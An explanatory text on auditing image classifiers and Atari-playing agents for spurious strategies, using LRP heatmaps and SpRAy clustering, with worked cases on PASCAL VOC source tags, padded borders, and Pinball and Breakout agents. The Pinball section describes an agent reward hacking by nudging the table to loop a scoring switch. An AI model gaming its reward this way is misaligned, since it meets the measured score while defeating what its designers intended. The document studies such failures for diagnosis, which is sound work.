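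Anders and colleagues compared layers of VGG16, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, by measuring how clearly groups of heatmaps separated at the input and at several hidden layers. They tried between 2 and 32 groups at each. For "laptop" and "mountain bike", the groups separated best at the input. The suspicious laptop images were all software renderings of the same computer lid from the same angle, with different patterns printed on it. The mountain bike images shared a grey border and a watermark. For "swimming trunks", the groups separated best at the fourth layer, where one group consisted of men's bare upper bodies in various poses. The researchers concluded that simple artifacts tend to separate early in the network and complex ones later. Three classes are weak evidence for a general rule, so it makes sense to try more than one layer.

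The last step, assigning heatmaps to groups, can use almost any clustering algorithm. With k-means, the auditor chooses the number of groups in advance, and the algorithm assigns each point to the group with the nearest average. Agglomerative clustering starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. DBSCAN finds dense regions and requires a definition of "dense" instead of a number of groups. An auditor who sees a clear eigengap can use it to set the number of groups for k-means, while DBSCAN makes more sense if a few odd heatmaps don't fit in any group.

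Lapuschkin and colleagues don't explain why they chose spectral clustering over applying k-means directly to the heatmaps, which might seem simpler. Delzer and Bender suggest that it was because spectral clustering can find groups of irregular shape. For example, heatmaps of a horse that stands further and further to the right would form a long chain. K-means might cut this chain in the middle, because the first and last heatmaps have little in common. In the graph used by spectral clustering, links between neighbouring heatmaps hold the chain together.

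### Which groups to open first

PASCAL VOC has only 20 classes, so Lapuschkin and colleagues could look at the eigenvalues of each. They ranked the classes by the second eigenvalue, because a value near 0 means that some of the heatmaps are almost separate from the rest. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" had the smallest second eigenvalue and "boat" the next smallest, with a noticeable jump to "car" in third place. Most other classes had a large second eigenvalue and evenly spaced eigenvalues after it, as a single well-connected group would.

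The second eigenvalue doesn't capture everything, however. "Aeroplane" ranked only third by this measure for the neural network, but the researchers noticed it because of a series of unusually large gaps among its smallest eigenvalues.

Comparing such lists by eye is impractical with 1,000 classes, so Anders and colleagues use a separability score, τ, instead. They cluster each class's spectral embedding several times. For each clustering, they measure the separation between groups with Fisher discriminant analysis, which finds the directions in which groups lie far apart relative to the spread within each group. The score τ is the average of these measurements. A high τ suggests that the model treats some images of the class very differently from others. Anders and colleagues also draw their pictures from the spectral embedding, so the clouds match the assigned groups more closely than in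 the original method.

To check the score τ, the researchers examined the 20 ImageNet classes where it was highest, the 20 where it was lowest and 63 others chosen at random, and judged by hand whether each contained a likely artifact. The ranking agreed well with their judgements among the top 20. In the other two sets the agreement was close to random, partly because there were few artifacts to find, though even some of the lowest-ranked classes contained one. The same researchers proposed the score and made the judgements, so an independent check would be more convincing.

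The coloured digits provide a test with a known answer. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks, each on a dataset in which about 20% of the images of one digit had a distinctive colour. They then coloured every test image. A network that had learned to associate the colour with that one digit would now mistake many other digits for it.

Six networks had a high τ, and five of them fell below 30% accuracy on the coloured images. The sixth, for the digit 1, made mistakes much less often. Two networks, for 2 and 4, had barely learned the colour. The one for 8 often labelled coloured digits "8", yet its τ was close to 0. An auditor can use τ to decide which classes to check first, but a low value doesn't rule out a Clever Hans strategy.

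Within a class, Anders and colleagues rank the groups by removing each in turn and recomputing τ. The group whose removal lowers τ the most contributes most to the separation, so the auditor opens it first. Lower-ranked groups are worth checking too. In the swimming trunks class, the top two of the 32 groups contained valid pictures of swimming trunks, and the bare upper bodies came third.

### Grouping by concept

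A hidden layer usually has many channels, each with its own relevance map. Averaging each map over all positions leaves one number per channel. Each image is then represented by a list of how much each channel contributed to the prediction, regardless of where the feature appeared. To the extent that a channel corresponds to a recognisable concept, SpRAy now groups predictions by concept instead of by location.

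The small network with a horse and a tag shows the difference. Its two hidden neurons have relevances of 2 and 6 with the tag present, and 2 and 0 without it, because the second neuron no longer responds. The lists (2, 6) and (2, 0) are far apart, and would be just as far apart if the tag moved to another corner of a real photograph. Averaging discards information about position, so it should also make it harder to find a strategy that depends on where something is.

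Delzer and Bender tried this kind of averaging, along with raw relevances and shrunken maps. They computed the relevances with CRP, the channel-by-channel extension of LRP, using the zennit-crp software package. They started from the second-to-last layer and tried earlier ones, varied the number of eigenvectors in the spectral embedding, and compared four clustering algorithms.

They also plotted the results with t-SNE and UMAP, a similar technique. When the automatic groups weren't good enough, they used the program ViRelAy to mark groups in these plots by hand. ViRelAy makes it easier to turn a visible group of points into a set of labelled images, which several repair methods need. The original version of SpRAy needs less specialised software, since the general machine-learning library scikit-learn includes both spectral clustering and t-SNE.

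### What a person still has to judge

Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarised the strategies for identifying horses "without any human interaction", but elsewhere they call the method semi-automated, which is more accurate. The algorithm can group heatmaps, but a person has to look at them to see that they all highlight a copyright tag, and to recognise that the tag isn't part of the horse.

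Some groups are harder to judge. One of the four horse strategies relied on the wooden hurdles used in riding competitions. Hurdles make a horse more likely, so whether they are acceptable evidence depends on the task, as with the grass behind a cow. Anders and colleagues add that the decision often takes expert knowledge. In medical images, for example, the auditor may need a doctor to say whether a highlighted patch of tissue is relevant to the diagnosis.

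Choosing the settings also takes human judgement. Delzer and Bender found acceptable groups for some of their datasets only after extensive tuning, and found none for others. They could recognise a good result because they knew which spurious feature they were looking for. They doubt that someone who didn't know what the feature was, or whether there was one, would have found the same groups. An auditor in that position can try several layers and numbers of neighbours and take seriously any group that keeps appearing.

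## Worked case: source tags and padded borders in PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC 2007 contains 9,963 photographs covering 20 classes of objects, such as horses, boats and aeroplanes. Samek and Müller (2019) report in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the dataset's organisers collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, and that many of the horse photographs had a copyright mark. Neither the organisers nor the researchers who competed on the benchmark noticed this for years.

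Bach and colleagues first reported the tag in *Analyzing Classifiers*, which they posted in December 2015 and presented at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2016. The conference version gives the first author's name as Sebastian Lapuschkin, who also led the 2019 study. In that study, he and his colleagues applied SpRAy to the same two models and found a second artifact in the model that had seemed sound.

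### Two models with almost the same score on horses

The first model was the Fisher vector classifier, a set of 20 separate classifiers, one for each class, trained on the VOC 2007 training images. It works on greyscale versions of the photographs. It describes seven smaller areas of each photograph separately (three strips and four quarters), so it can give a pattern a high weight in the bottom left quarter and no weight elsewhere.

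The second model was a neural network that other researchers had trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it 20 outputs, one per VOC class, and fine-tuned it by continuing its training on VOC 2012, a later edition of the benchmark. They cut five overlapping squares from each photograph and added a mirror image of each square, which gave them 115,300 training images.

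They tested both models on the VOC 2007 test images. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.45% and the network 81.60%. The difference was not statistically significant, so these scores gave little reason to prefer either model for detecting horses. Over all 20 classes the network was clearly better, with a reported mean of 72.12% against 59.99%. (The network's printed class scores average 71.76%, which doesn't change the comparison.) Much of its lead came from animals other than horses. For birds, it scored 80.77% and the Fisher vector classifier 45.90%.

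### What the heatmaps highlighted

In the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap for a tagged horse photograph, nearly all the relevance lay on the copyright text in the bottom left corner. The network's heatmap for the same photograph highlighted the horse and rider. Bach and colleagues then averaged the heatmaps of many horse photographs, and the bottom left corner also stood out in the average, so the pattern was not limited to one image. They checked the data and found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse images. The tagged photographs came from a single online archive of horse pictures.

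Samek and Müller note that one heatmap can be enough to reveal a fault like this, whereas measuring a model's accuracy takes a large test set. But one heatmap doesn't show how often the model relies on the tag. SpRAy divided the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four groups:

- a horse, usually with a rider
- a source tag in an upright photograph
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition
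- a source tag in a wide photograph

The tag cannot explain the whole score. In the invented collection of 1,000 images, a rule that used only the tag had an average precision of about a third, far below 80%. The Fisher vector classifier must therefore have found something useful in the untagged photographs. Many of them show riding competitions, and their heatmaps highlight the hurdles, with little relevance on the horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this is because tags and hurdles are simple patterns that are easy to learn, while a horse looks different from every side and in every gait.

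### Editing the photographs

To test whether the tag affected the output, the researchers removed it from a horse photograph and ran both models again. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output and heatmap barely changed.

They then tried the reverse, starting with a picture of a sports car they had placed on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse, but when they added the tag, it reported one. This edit is the more striking of the two because it showed that the tag could produce the answer "horse" without a horse in the picture, whereas removing the tag could only show that the classifier needed it for that photograph.

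Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the result as a change from "car" to "horse", but the pictures they show are for the horse classifier only. Each class has its own classifier, so the one for cars may well have still detected a car. The meadow could also have helped, since grass is common in photographs of horses and the picture may have started closer to the horse classifier's threshold than a car in a street would have. Neither point casts much doubt on the conclusion, because only the tag changed between the two versions.

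A bigger limitation is that the paper shows only three edited photographs, two of horses with the tag removed and one of a car with a tag added. These are enough to prove that the tag can decide the answer, but too few to show how often it does.

To measure that, an auditor could remove the tag from every tagged horse photograph in the test set and count how many horses the classifier then misses. Suppose, hypothetically, that the classifier finds 90% of the tagged horses before the edit and 50% after. Recall on those photographs drops by 40 points, but because they are only a fifth of the horse photographs, overall horse recall drops by 8 points. An auditor who looked only at overall recall might think the tag matters little.

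The second half of the test would be to paste the tag onto the thousands of test photographs without horses and count the false alarms. It would also help to paste other text of the same size into the same corner, and the original tag into other corners. If any small white text had the same effect, street signs and captions would mislead the classifier too. Position plausibly matters, because the classifier uses separate numbers for each quarter of the image, but these three examples can't show whether it does.

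### Comparing photographs with and without a tag

The researchers made one comparison on the whole horse class, using unedited photographs. They followed a method that Rajalingham and colleagues had used to compare object recognition in humans, monkeys and neural networks. It groups test images by a visible property and checks whether a model does better on one group than on another. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the horse photographs by brightness, by the size and shape of the horse's bounding box (the rectangle that annotators had drawn around it), and by the two features from SpRAy, the tag and the hurdle.

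The Fisher vector classifier had considerably higher recall on photographs with a tag than on those without, while the network's recall was much the same on both. This comparison supports the results of the edits and covers far more photographs. The Fisher vector classifier's difference in recall would be weaker evidence on its own, because the tagged photographs came from one archive and could have been clearer pictures of horses. The network's similar recall on both groups counts against that explanation, because clearer pictures should have been easier for it too.

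The result for hurdles shows how such a comparison can mislead. Both models had higher recall on photographs with hurdles, but the heatmaps suggested that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. Its relevance lay on them, while the network's lay on the horse and the rider's knees. Photographers at these events tend to take the horse from the front in mid-jump, which gives it a tall, narrow bounding box. The network found every horse in the group with the tallest and narrowest boxes, so it probably did well on hurdle photographs because they show the horse in a pose that it recognises easily.

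An auditor who compared groups without heatmaps would have concluded that the network used the hurdles. Editing the photographs would be the better check, as it was for the tag. Removing the hurdles but keeping the horses would show whether either model needs the hurdles, but Lapuschkin and colleagues don't report doing this.

### Boats, water and a measure of context

The Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 70.88% for boats, compared with 77.20% for the network. The Fisher vector heatmaps put most of the relevance on the water in the lower part of the picture. The boats themselves often had negative relevance because they hid part of the water. In one photograph, a person standing in front of the water also counted as evidence against a boat, although people appear in almost a third of the boat pictures. In some pictures, parts of the boats did count in favour, such as the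 masts that crossed the horizon in a harbour scene.

To test the classifiers without water, the researchers used a picture of a shipwreck on land. The outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat in the network, but the Fisher vector classifier showed strong evidence against a boat and predicted "aeroplane". This is again a single picture, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. Testing on a collection of pictures of boats on trailers and in dry docks would show how much the score of 70.88% depends on water.

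Bach and colleagues wanted a number for how much a model relies on an object's surroundings. They used the bounding boxes that come with PASCAL VOC and calculated the ratio

μ = (average positive relevance per pixel outside the box) / (average positive relevance per pixel inside the box)

for each photograph, then averaged it over the class. If the pixels inside the box have an average relevance of 4 and those outside have an average of 1, μ is 0.25. A ratio of 1 means that a pixel of background counts for as much as a pixel of the object. The table gives the ratios for six classes next to the average precision.

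| Class | Average precision, Fisher vector | Average precision, network | μ, Fisher vector | μ, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 80.96% | 86.30% | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Chair | 51.92% | 51.04% | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The Fisher vector classifier had the higher ratio for most classes, and boats were the extreme case. For aeroplanes, it relied on clear sky in the top left and top right of the image, and anything that blocked the sky, such as a tree or even part of the aeroplane, counted as evidence against the aeroplane class.

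Nobody would have found the tag from the ratio, though, because seven classes have a higher Fisher vector ratio than horses do. Most horse photographs have no tag to raise the average, and in the rest the tag covers only a few of the pixels averaged outside the box. A hurdle may also lie partly inside the box of the horse jumping over it.

A low ratio doesn't prove that a strategy is good either. For sheep, the Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on the texture of the wool, which is inside the box, and did not use the animal's shape. The network used the outline and scored about 25 points higher. The boxes are also imprecise. In an example from Bach and colleagues, the box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle contains a lot of sky, so relevance on that sky counts as relevance on the aeroplane.

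### The network's padded borders

Bach and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the network based its decisions on the object and ignored the context, so it seemed to be the model to trust. The aeroplane class seemed to be the best example, with a high score and the lowest context ratio of all 20 classes. Researchers later used SpRAy to find an artifact in this class.

The artifact came from how the researchers prepared the images. The network needs square input, but most photographs are wider than they are tall. The researchers shrank each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels, then filled the rest of the square by repeating the pixels at the edge. This produces coloured streaks where the edge shows a tree and a smooth blue band where it shows clear sky. Aeroplane photographs often have sky at both the top and bottom edges, so these bands were correlated with the label "aeroplane"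 in both the training and test images.

In one small group of aeroplane heatmaps, the relevance was concentrated on the top and bottom borders. The photographs behind these heatmaps all showed aeroplanes against blue sky.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this suspicion more thoroughly than the one about the tag. They prepared every test photograph in six ways and compared the network's average score for "aeroplane":

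1. Repeat the edge pixels, as before.
2. Mirror the picture at its edge, which can continue clouds or buildings into the border.
3. Cut the largest possible square out of the middle, so that no padding is needed.
4. Fill the border with a sky blue taken from one of the test images.
5. Fill it with a single random colour.
6. Fill it with random noise, so that every pixel has a different value.

For photographs of aeroplanes, all five alternatives lowered the average score. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than a random plain colour or cropping did. One would expect this order from a network that uses a smooth, sky-coloured border as evidence of an aeroplane. In the two example photographs, the sky-blue border even raised the score slightly, and either strengthened the relevance at the border or produced it where there had been none.

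The researchers then did the same with all the test photographs that had no aeroplane label. Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the score for "aeroplane", while a plain border in a suitable colour raised it. About 3,800 of the photographs were wide and got padding at the top and bottom, and about 900 were upright and got it at the sides. Plain borders raised the score more in the wide photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest this is because a photographer who points the camera up at an aeroplane leaves out the ground and the rooftops, so the top and bottom of the picture are both sky.

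None of the six versions is a perfect test. Cropping removes the border but also enlarges whatever is in the middle. Noise is unlike anything in the fine-tuning images, so its unfamiliarity could explain some of the drop in score. But the heatmaps in the middle of the picture barely changed when the borders were noise, and unfamiliarity can hardly explain how the plain colours changed the score, since the effect depended on the colour. Together, the six versions and the two sets of photographs are much stronger evidence than three edited pictures.

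The results are average changes in the score, and Lapuschkin and colleagues don't say how many photographs changed their label, which an auditor would want to know. They think the network does not mainly depend on the border to recognise aeroplanes, because little relevance usually lies outside the box. The border seems to have been an extra cue, like the tag in the second of the two invented models that recognise horses by their shape. They see a risk of false alarms, since a camera pointed at an empty sky would supply the smooth borders that the network associates with aeroplanes.

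The padding also differs from the tag after deployment. A horse photograph from a new source probably has no tag, so the Fisher vector classifier loses its cue. But the program that prepares the network's input adds the padding, and a developer who deploys the network will probably deploy that program with it. Every new wide photograph then gets the same borders, whatever its source.

### Why the two models learned different things

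Lapuschkin and colleagues give several reasons why the Fisher vector classifier relied on tags and water while the network relied mostly on the objects. One is that the classifier divides the picture into areas and represents each with its own numbers, so training can pick out the numbers that best predict the label, such as those for the bottom left quarter. Another is that VOC 2007 is small and not very varied, so accidental patterns are common in it.

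The third reason is the network's earlier training. ImageNet contains classes such as "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), "zebra" and several kinds of cat. The network had already learned to detect such animals from a large, varied collection, so for PASCAL VOC it mainly had to sort what it could detect into new classes. Bach and colleagues also pointed to depth. Of three networks compared on ImageNet, the deepest, GoogleNet, was the most accurate and relied least on context. They added that its other design features could have contributed.

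These explanations are reasonable, but the experiments don't separate them. The two models differ in design, in earlier training and in the photographs they learned the VOC classes from. The researchers report the number of tagged horse photographs only for VOC 2007, but the network was trained on VOC 2012. If tags are rarer there, the network may not rely on them because few of its training photographs had them.

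Heatmaps from another network suggest that a neural network can pick up the tag as well. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to check how certain a heatmap is. The method switches off random neurons to get many slightly different versions of a network, computes an LRP heatmap for each, and finds the range of values at every pixel. If a pixel's relevance is positive at the fifth percentile, it is positive in 95% of the versions. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) applied a related method to horses in VOC 2007. In one photograph the relevance lay on the watermark with high certainty, and in another it lay on the rider. The evidence is limited to these two heatmaps, with no edits to confirm them.

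Two further experiments would help decide between the explanations. One would train the Fisher vector classifier without dividing the picture into areas, to see if it still relied on the tag. The other would fine-tune the same network on VOC 2007 instead of VOC 2012. The network's reliance on padding already shows that earlier training on ImageNet doesn't protect a network from every artifact. Lapuschkin and colleagues wonder whether the padding used in that earlier training also had an effect.

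### When context is fair evidence

Few people would defend the source tag as evidence for a horse, but water is harder to dismiss as evidence for a boat. Boats are usually on water, so a person who sees a blurred shape on a lake will reasonably guess that it is a boat. Bach and colleagues accept that much of the relevance can lie outside the object, and they consider it sensible for a classifier to use rails to find trains and tableware to find dining tables.

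Whether a classifier can acceptably rely on context depends partly on where it will be used. Boats at a harbour entrance are rarely out of the water, so a classifier that relies on water may recognise them well for years. It would regularly miss boats in a boatyard, where they are often on land. It could also be useless for detecting when a boat arrives at the harbour, since the water is always in view. PASCAL VOC would not reveal this last failure, because most of its images without boats contain no water.

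It also matters whether the model uses context in addition to the object or instead of it. A classifier that relies partly on water but more on the hull can still use the hull as evidence when the boat is on a trailer. The Fisher vector classifier often counted the boat itself as evidence against a boat, which is hard to justify for any use.

Both models relied heavily on context to classify chairs, sofas and dining tables because these objects appear together in so many PASCAL VOC photographs. For chairs, the network's ratio was 0.68, higher than the Fisher vector classifier's 0.55. If nearly every sofa in the training set stands near a table, a model that detects living rooms will score almost as well as one that detects sofas. To tell a living-room detector from a sofa detector, an auditor would need photographs of sofas on their own, such as on a pavement, and of living rooms without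 sofas.

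## Worked case: game-playing agents in Pinball and Breakout

A program that plays a game learns from the score rather than from labels people gave to photographs, as an image classifier does. A high score can mislead for the additional reason that it may reward something other than good play. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined neural networks that play Video Pinball and Breakout, two Atari 2600 games. Networks of this design had already outscored human players at both.

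### How the agent chooses an action

An agent is a program that observes an environment and acts in it. The agent's input is the last four frames of the game, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. For each action (left, right, fire or do nothing in Breakout), the network outputs a Q-value, which predicts the total reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value and repeats it for four frames. One time in ten, it picks a random action instead.

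Training moves each Q-value towards a better-informed estimate:

target = reward just received + γ · (highest Q-value in the next situation)

The discount factor γ is a number below 1, so points count for more if they come sooner. An action that earns nothing now can still have a high Q-value if it leads to a situation where a later action has one. The training examples come from a replay memory, which stores up to a million past moves.

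LRP starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and passes it back to the pixels of the four frames. Lapuschkin and colleagues summed the four results into one heatmap.

### Pinball without flippers

In Video Pinball, the player uses flippers at the bottom of the table to stop the ball from falling out. The player can also nudge the table to change the ball's path, but too much nudging causes a "tilt", which the game penalises. The trained agent steered the ball by nudging alone and kept just below the tilt threshold. A typical sequence went like this:

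1. The agent nudged the ball towards a pipe at the top right. The relevance lay on the ball and the pipe.
2. The ball went through the pipe four times. Each pass earned points and changed the icons at the bottom of the screen, which now also had high relevance.
3. After the fourth pass, the screen flashed and the game awarded an extra ball. (Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that the fourth pass activates a score multiplier.) The relevance disappeared from the icons and gathered on another pipe at the top left.
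4. The agent nudged the ball to the left and bounced it through that pipe indefinitely. Each pass earned points and increased a bonus that the game pays when the player loses the ball.

Anyone watching could see the ball going back and forth, but it is harder to tell whether the agent would use the flippers if it needed them. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the heatmaps from a single game showed clearly that the agent ignored the flippers, while an observer would have to watch many more games to conclude this.

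That is probably right for the games they examined, but the ball may seldom have come near the flippers. In Breakout, the paddle had high relevance only briefly, when the ball was falling and close to it. An auditor could check for the same pattern in Pinball by starting games with the ball just above the flippers.

The icons are a better example of what heatmaps can add. The relevance on them suggests that the agent used them to track its progress and moved on to the left pipe when they were complete, which an observer would have had little reason to suspect. The researchers didn't test this by changing the icons. If the agent does rely on them, showing the completed set after two passes should make it move left too early.

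### A spurious feature or an exploitable score

The Pinball agent isn't a Clever Hans predictor in the sense that the horse classifier is, because the scoring switch it uses really does produce points. Disabling the switch would reduce the agent's reward, whereas a horse photograph without the source tag still shows a horse. The fault lies in using the game's score to measure skill at pinball. AI safety researchers usually call the agent's behavior reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

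Lapuschkin and colleagues discuss both kinds of case as examples of what people would call cheating, but they distinguish the causes. They describe the tag as an artifact of the dataset, the padded borders as an artifact of training, and nudging as a loophole in the game.

They also ask whether the Pinball agent is cheating. It stays within the rules of the software and maximises long-term reward, as it was trained to do. But human players also share unwritten ideas of fair play, and others may not want to play with those who ignore them. An agent faces no such consequence unless someone builds it into the game or the reward. The researchers conclude that, from the agent's point of view, nudging is a clever strategy rather than cheating. They say the same of digging tunnels in Breakout, although human players do that too and it's hard to see which unwritten rule it would break.

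The distinction affects how an auditor can find the problem. Testing on new photographs without tags would expose the horse classifier's flaw, but more games of Video Pinball would only confirm that nudging works. The auditor has to compare the agent's strategy with its purpose. Nudging is fine if the goal is a high score in this software, but on a real table the agent would probably fail quickly, because real machines tilt after a few strong movements. The lenient tilt threshold would then resemble the tag, since the agent's success would depend on something present in training but missing in use. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that even in the Atari version, the agent might do well only until an update prevents excessive nudging.

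### Measuring relevance during training in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. If the ball breaks through to the space above the wall, it can bounce between the ceiling and the top bricks for a long time, earning points quickly while the player does nothing.

The heatmaps of a trained agent changed during a game. At first, nearly all the relevance was on the ball. Later, some of it was on the leftmost column of bricks, where the agent was digging a tunnel. Once the tunnel was open, a cloud of relevance remained above the wall, even while the ball was below it.

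To find out when this pattern developed, Lapuschkin and colleagues trained the agent six times and saved 200 snapshots of the network in each run, one after every 100,000 updates (an epoch). They recorded a game by a fully trained agent and gave every snapshot the same frames from it. An early snapshot playing its own games would rarely have got far enough to produce a tunnel. For each object, they then calculated its relative relevance:

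r = (relevance on object / total relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object)

A value of 1 means the object's pixels have the same relevance as the average pixel. If the paddle covers 1% of the frame and has 5% of the relevance, r is 5. Dividing by the total matters because better-trained networks generally predict higher Q-values, which would otherwise raise the relevance of every object.

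Relevance on the ball rose first, before the network could play even moderately well, and relevance on the paddle rose a few epochs later. Relevance on the tunnel region, the cleared parts of the leftmost and rightmost columns, rose from about epoch 40 to epoch 80 and then stayed level. The researchers report that the agents also began trying to dig tunnels at around epoch 40.

This pattern depended on the network's design and the size of its replay memory. A network with one fully connected layer instead of two learned to follow the ball early, but returned only about three-quarters of the balls, and the tunnel never gained much relevance. With a replay memory of 50,000 moves, relevance shifted to the tunnel earlier and more gradually than with a million, and the tunnel's final relevance was lower. With five million, the shift came later and more abruptly. The researchers suggest that a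 very large memory keeps clumsy early games in the training data for longer.

They also compared the Q-values directly, dividing the difference between the highest and lowest by the highest. After two epochs, this ratio fluctuated without a clear pattern. After 200 epochs, it was close to zero except when a falling ball reached the height at which the agent had to act. This supports the claim that the agent had learned when the paddle matters, and the evidence doesn't depend on how LRP distributes relevance.

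### What gradient maps missed

Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the measurements with gradient maps. These maps highlighted the area around the ball instead of the ball itself, and gave hardly any weight to the tunnel region at any stage of training. The researchers conclude that LRP shows the agent's strategy more clearly.

A clearer heatmap isn't necessarily more accurate. The gradient could miss a tunnel that matters, because making an empty tunnel slightly greyer may not affect the Q-values even if filling it with bricks would change them a lot. But LRP could overstate the tunnel's importance. The network's first filters cover 8 × 8 pixels, about twice the width of a brick in the shrunken frames, and the w-squared rule ignores pixel values, so an empty tunnel can get relevance from neurons that respond to the bricks beside it.

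This can't easily explain why the relevance rose during training, since the frames and the rule stayed the same. The network must have learned something about that part of the screen. One could test whether it was the tunnel by filling the tunnel with bricks and comparing the Q-values, but the researchers don't report doing this.

### An agent that stops playing

After losing a ball in Breakout, the player has to press "fire" to launch the next one. The fully trained agent sometimes failed to do this late in the game. In the paper's example, the agent moved the paddle right, missed the ball and left the paddle half hidden at the edge of the screen. The relevance on the paddle fell almost to zero, and the agent kept choosing "right". Because the paddle couldn't move further, the next frames looked the same, the network produced the same Q-values, and the game never resumed.

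Lapuschkin and colleagues think the agent had seen too few situations with most of the bricks gone. It had pressed "fire" successfully in earlier stages of training but didn't do so here. A person who knows the rule would press "fire" however many bricks are left.

The deadlock lasts only if the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. In normal operation, one action in ten is random. If all four actions are equally likely to be picked at random, the agent randomly chooses "fire" once in 40 decisions on average, or in less than three seconds of play. The average score from ordinary games would therefore hardly reveal the fault.

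### Moving the tunnel

Other researchers had also used heatmaps to explain tunnelling. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reported that a Breakout agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, after which the tunnel's location stays highlighted until the tunnel is finished. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how well researchers had tested claims based on such heatmaps, which they call "saliency maps" regardless of the method used to make them. They found 46 such claims about agents in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with any further experiment.

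They then tested three explanations themselves. Many saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which produces screens that could never occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's state and let the software draw the new screen. They did this with *ToyBox*, a set of Atari games that Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) had rewritten for such tests.

If an agent recognises tunnels and aims at them, the highlighting should follow a tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the highlighting on the tunnel weakened when it moved left and strengthened when it moved right. To test whether the distance between paddle and tunnel explained this, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the highlighting still depended on the tunnel's location.

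The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often highlighted as strongly as the player's own figure. The researchers altered the display in four ways, such as fixing it at one number or changing it at random. The agent earned less, usually because it died early, but the highlighting of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting was between 0.04 and 0.27 for one of the methods. (Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these four correlations as insignificant, but by the p-values in their own appendix, three are significant. They are weak in any case.)

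Despite this result, the saliency maps did identify something the agent depended on. They highlighted the score display, and changing the display harmed the agent's play. They didn't show how the agent used the display or which changes would do the most harm. Because the display doesn't affect the enemies or the maze, it is a good candidate for a spurious feature.

The last test checked the impression that saliency maps highlight enemies more when they are close. In ordinary play, maps made by blurring parts of the screen showed a weak correlation between an enemy's distance and how strongly it was highlighted, from −0.19 to −0.32 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, distance had no consistent effect on the highlighting. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them.

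### Does the criticism apply to LRP?

Atrey and colleagues tested maps based on gradients, blurring and masking whole objects. They didn't test LRP or discuss the 2019 paper, and they trained their agent with A2C, which has no replay memory. Their objection to unnatural screens doesn't apply to LRP, which leaves the input unchanged. But going from "the tunnel is highlighted" to "the agent plans to dig a tunnel" requires the same inference whichever method produced the heatmap.

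Lapuschkin and colleagues measured tunnels only at the two sides of the wall, and their agent dug its tunnel on the left. Their results fit either an agent that recognises tunnels anywhere or one that has learned a reliable shot to the left and the value of an open column there. Foley and colleagues had already found evidence for such fixed habits without using heatmaps. They gave two agents boards with a tunnel that was complete except for one brick, and repeated this for every brick on the board. The agents still sent the ball to their usual places, one to the right side and the other to the centre column. Foley and colleagues describe them as "only good at making one specific tunnel", although the better one averaged 777 of a possible 864 points.

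These agents learned with another algorithm, so the 2019 agent may have been more flexible. Someone could test this by running the 2019 agent in ToyBox with the tunnel in the middle and checking whether the ball and the relevance go there.

### Later tests

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, asked whether such maps reflect what an agent has learned at all. They compared five methods that alter the input, found a problem with one and proposed a fix. LRP was again not among the methods.

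Beylier, Selder and colleagues responded more directly in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They used LRP to follow Breakout agents through training, as the 2019 study had done, and then changed the game to see whether the heatmaps predicted which changes would harm the agents. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: DQN, which the 2019 study used; QR-DQN, a variant of it; and A2C and PPO, which don't use a replay memory.

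| Algorithm | Share of relevance on bricks | Approximate score | Change in score with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | about 60% | 200 | close to −100% |
| QR-DQN | about 60% | 400 | close to −100% |
| A2C | about 20% | 400 | about 0% |
| PPO | about 20% | 400 | about 0% |

Changing the colour of the wall or the score display, which had little relevance, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO scored similarly in the normal game, so nobody could have told from the scores alone that QR-DQN would fail when the bricks changed colour. The bricks' colour doesn't affect how the ball bounces, and a human player would barely notice the change.

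The replay memory seems to be part of the cause. DQN agents with smaller memories had less relevance on the bricks and coped better with the new colours, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Three other saliency methods, including plain gradients, also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied more on the bricks, so the pattern is less likely to come from LRP's rules.

Beylier and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that Atrey and colleagues had asked for, but to test a simpler claim. They showed that some agents depend on how the bricks look, but didn't test whether any agent aims at tunnels.

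They also tested a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. Some relevance stayed on that ball throughout training, and the agents still hit it in some trials where they had to choose between the two balls.

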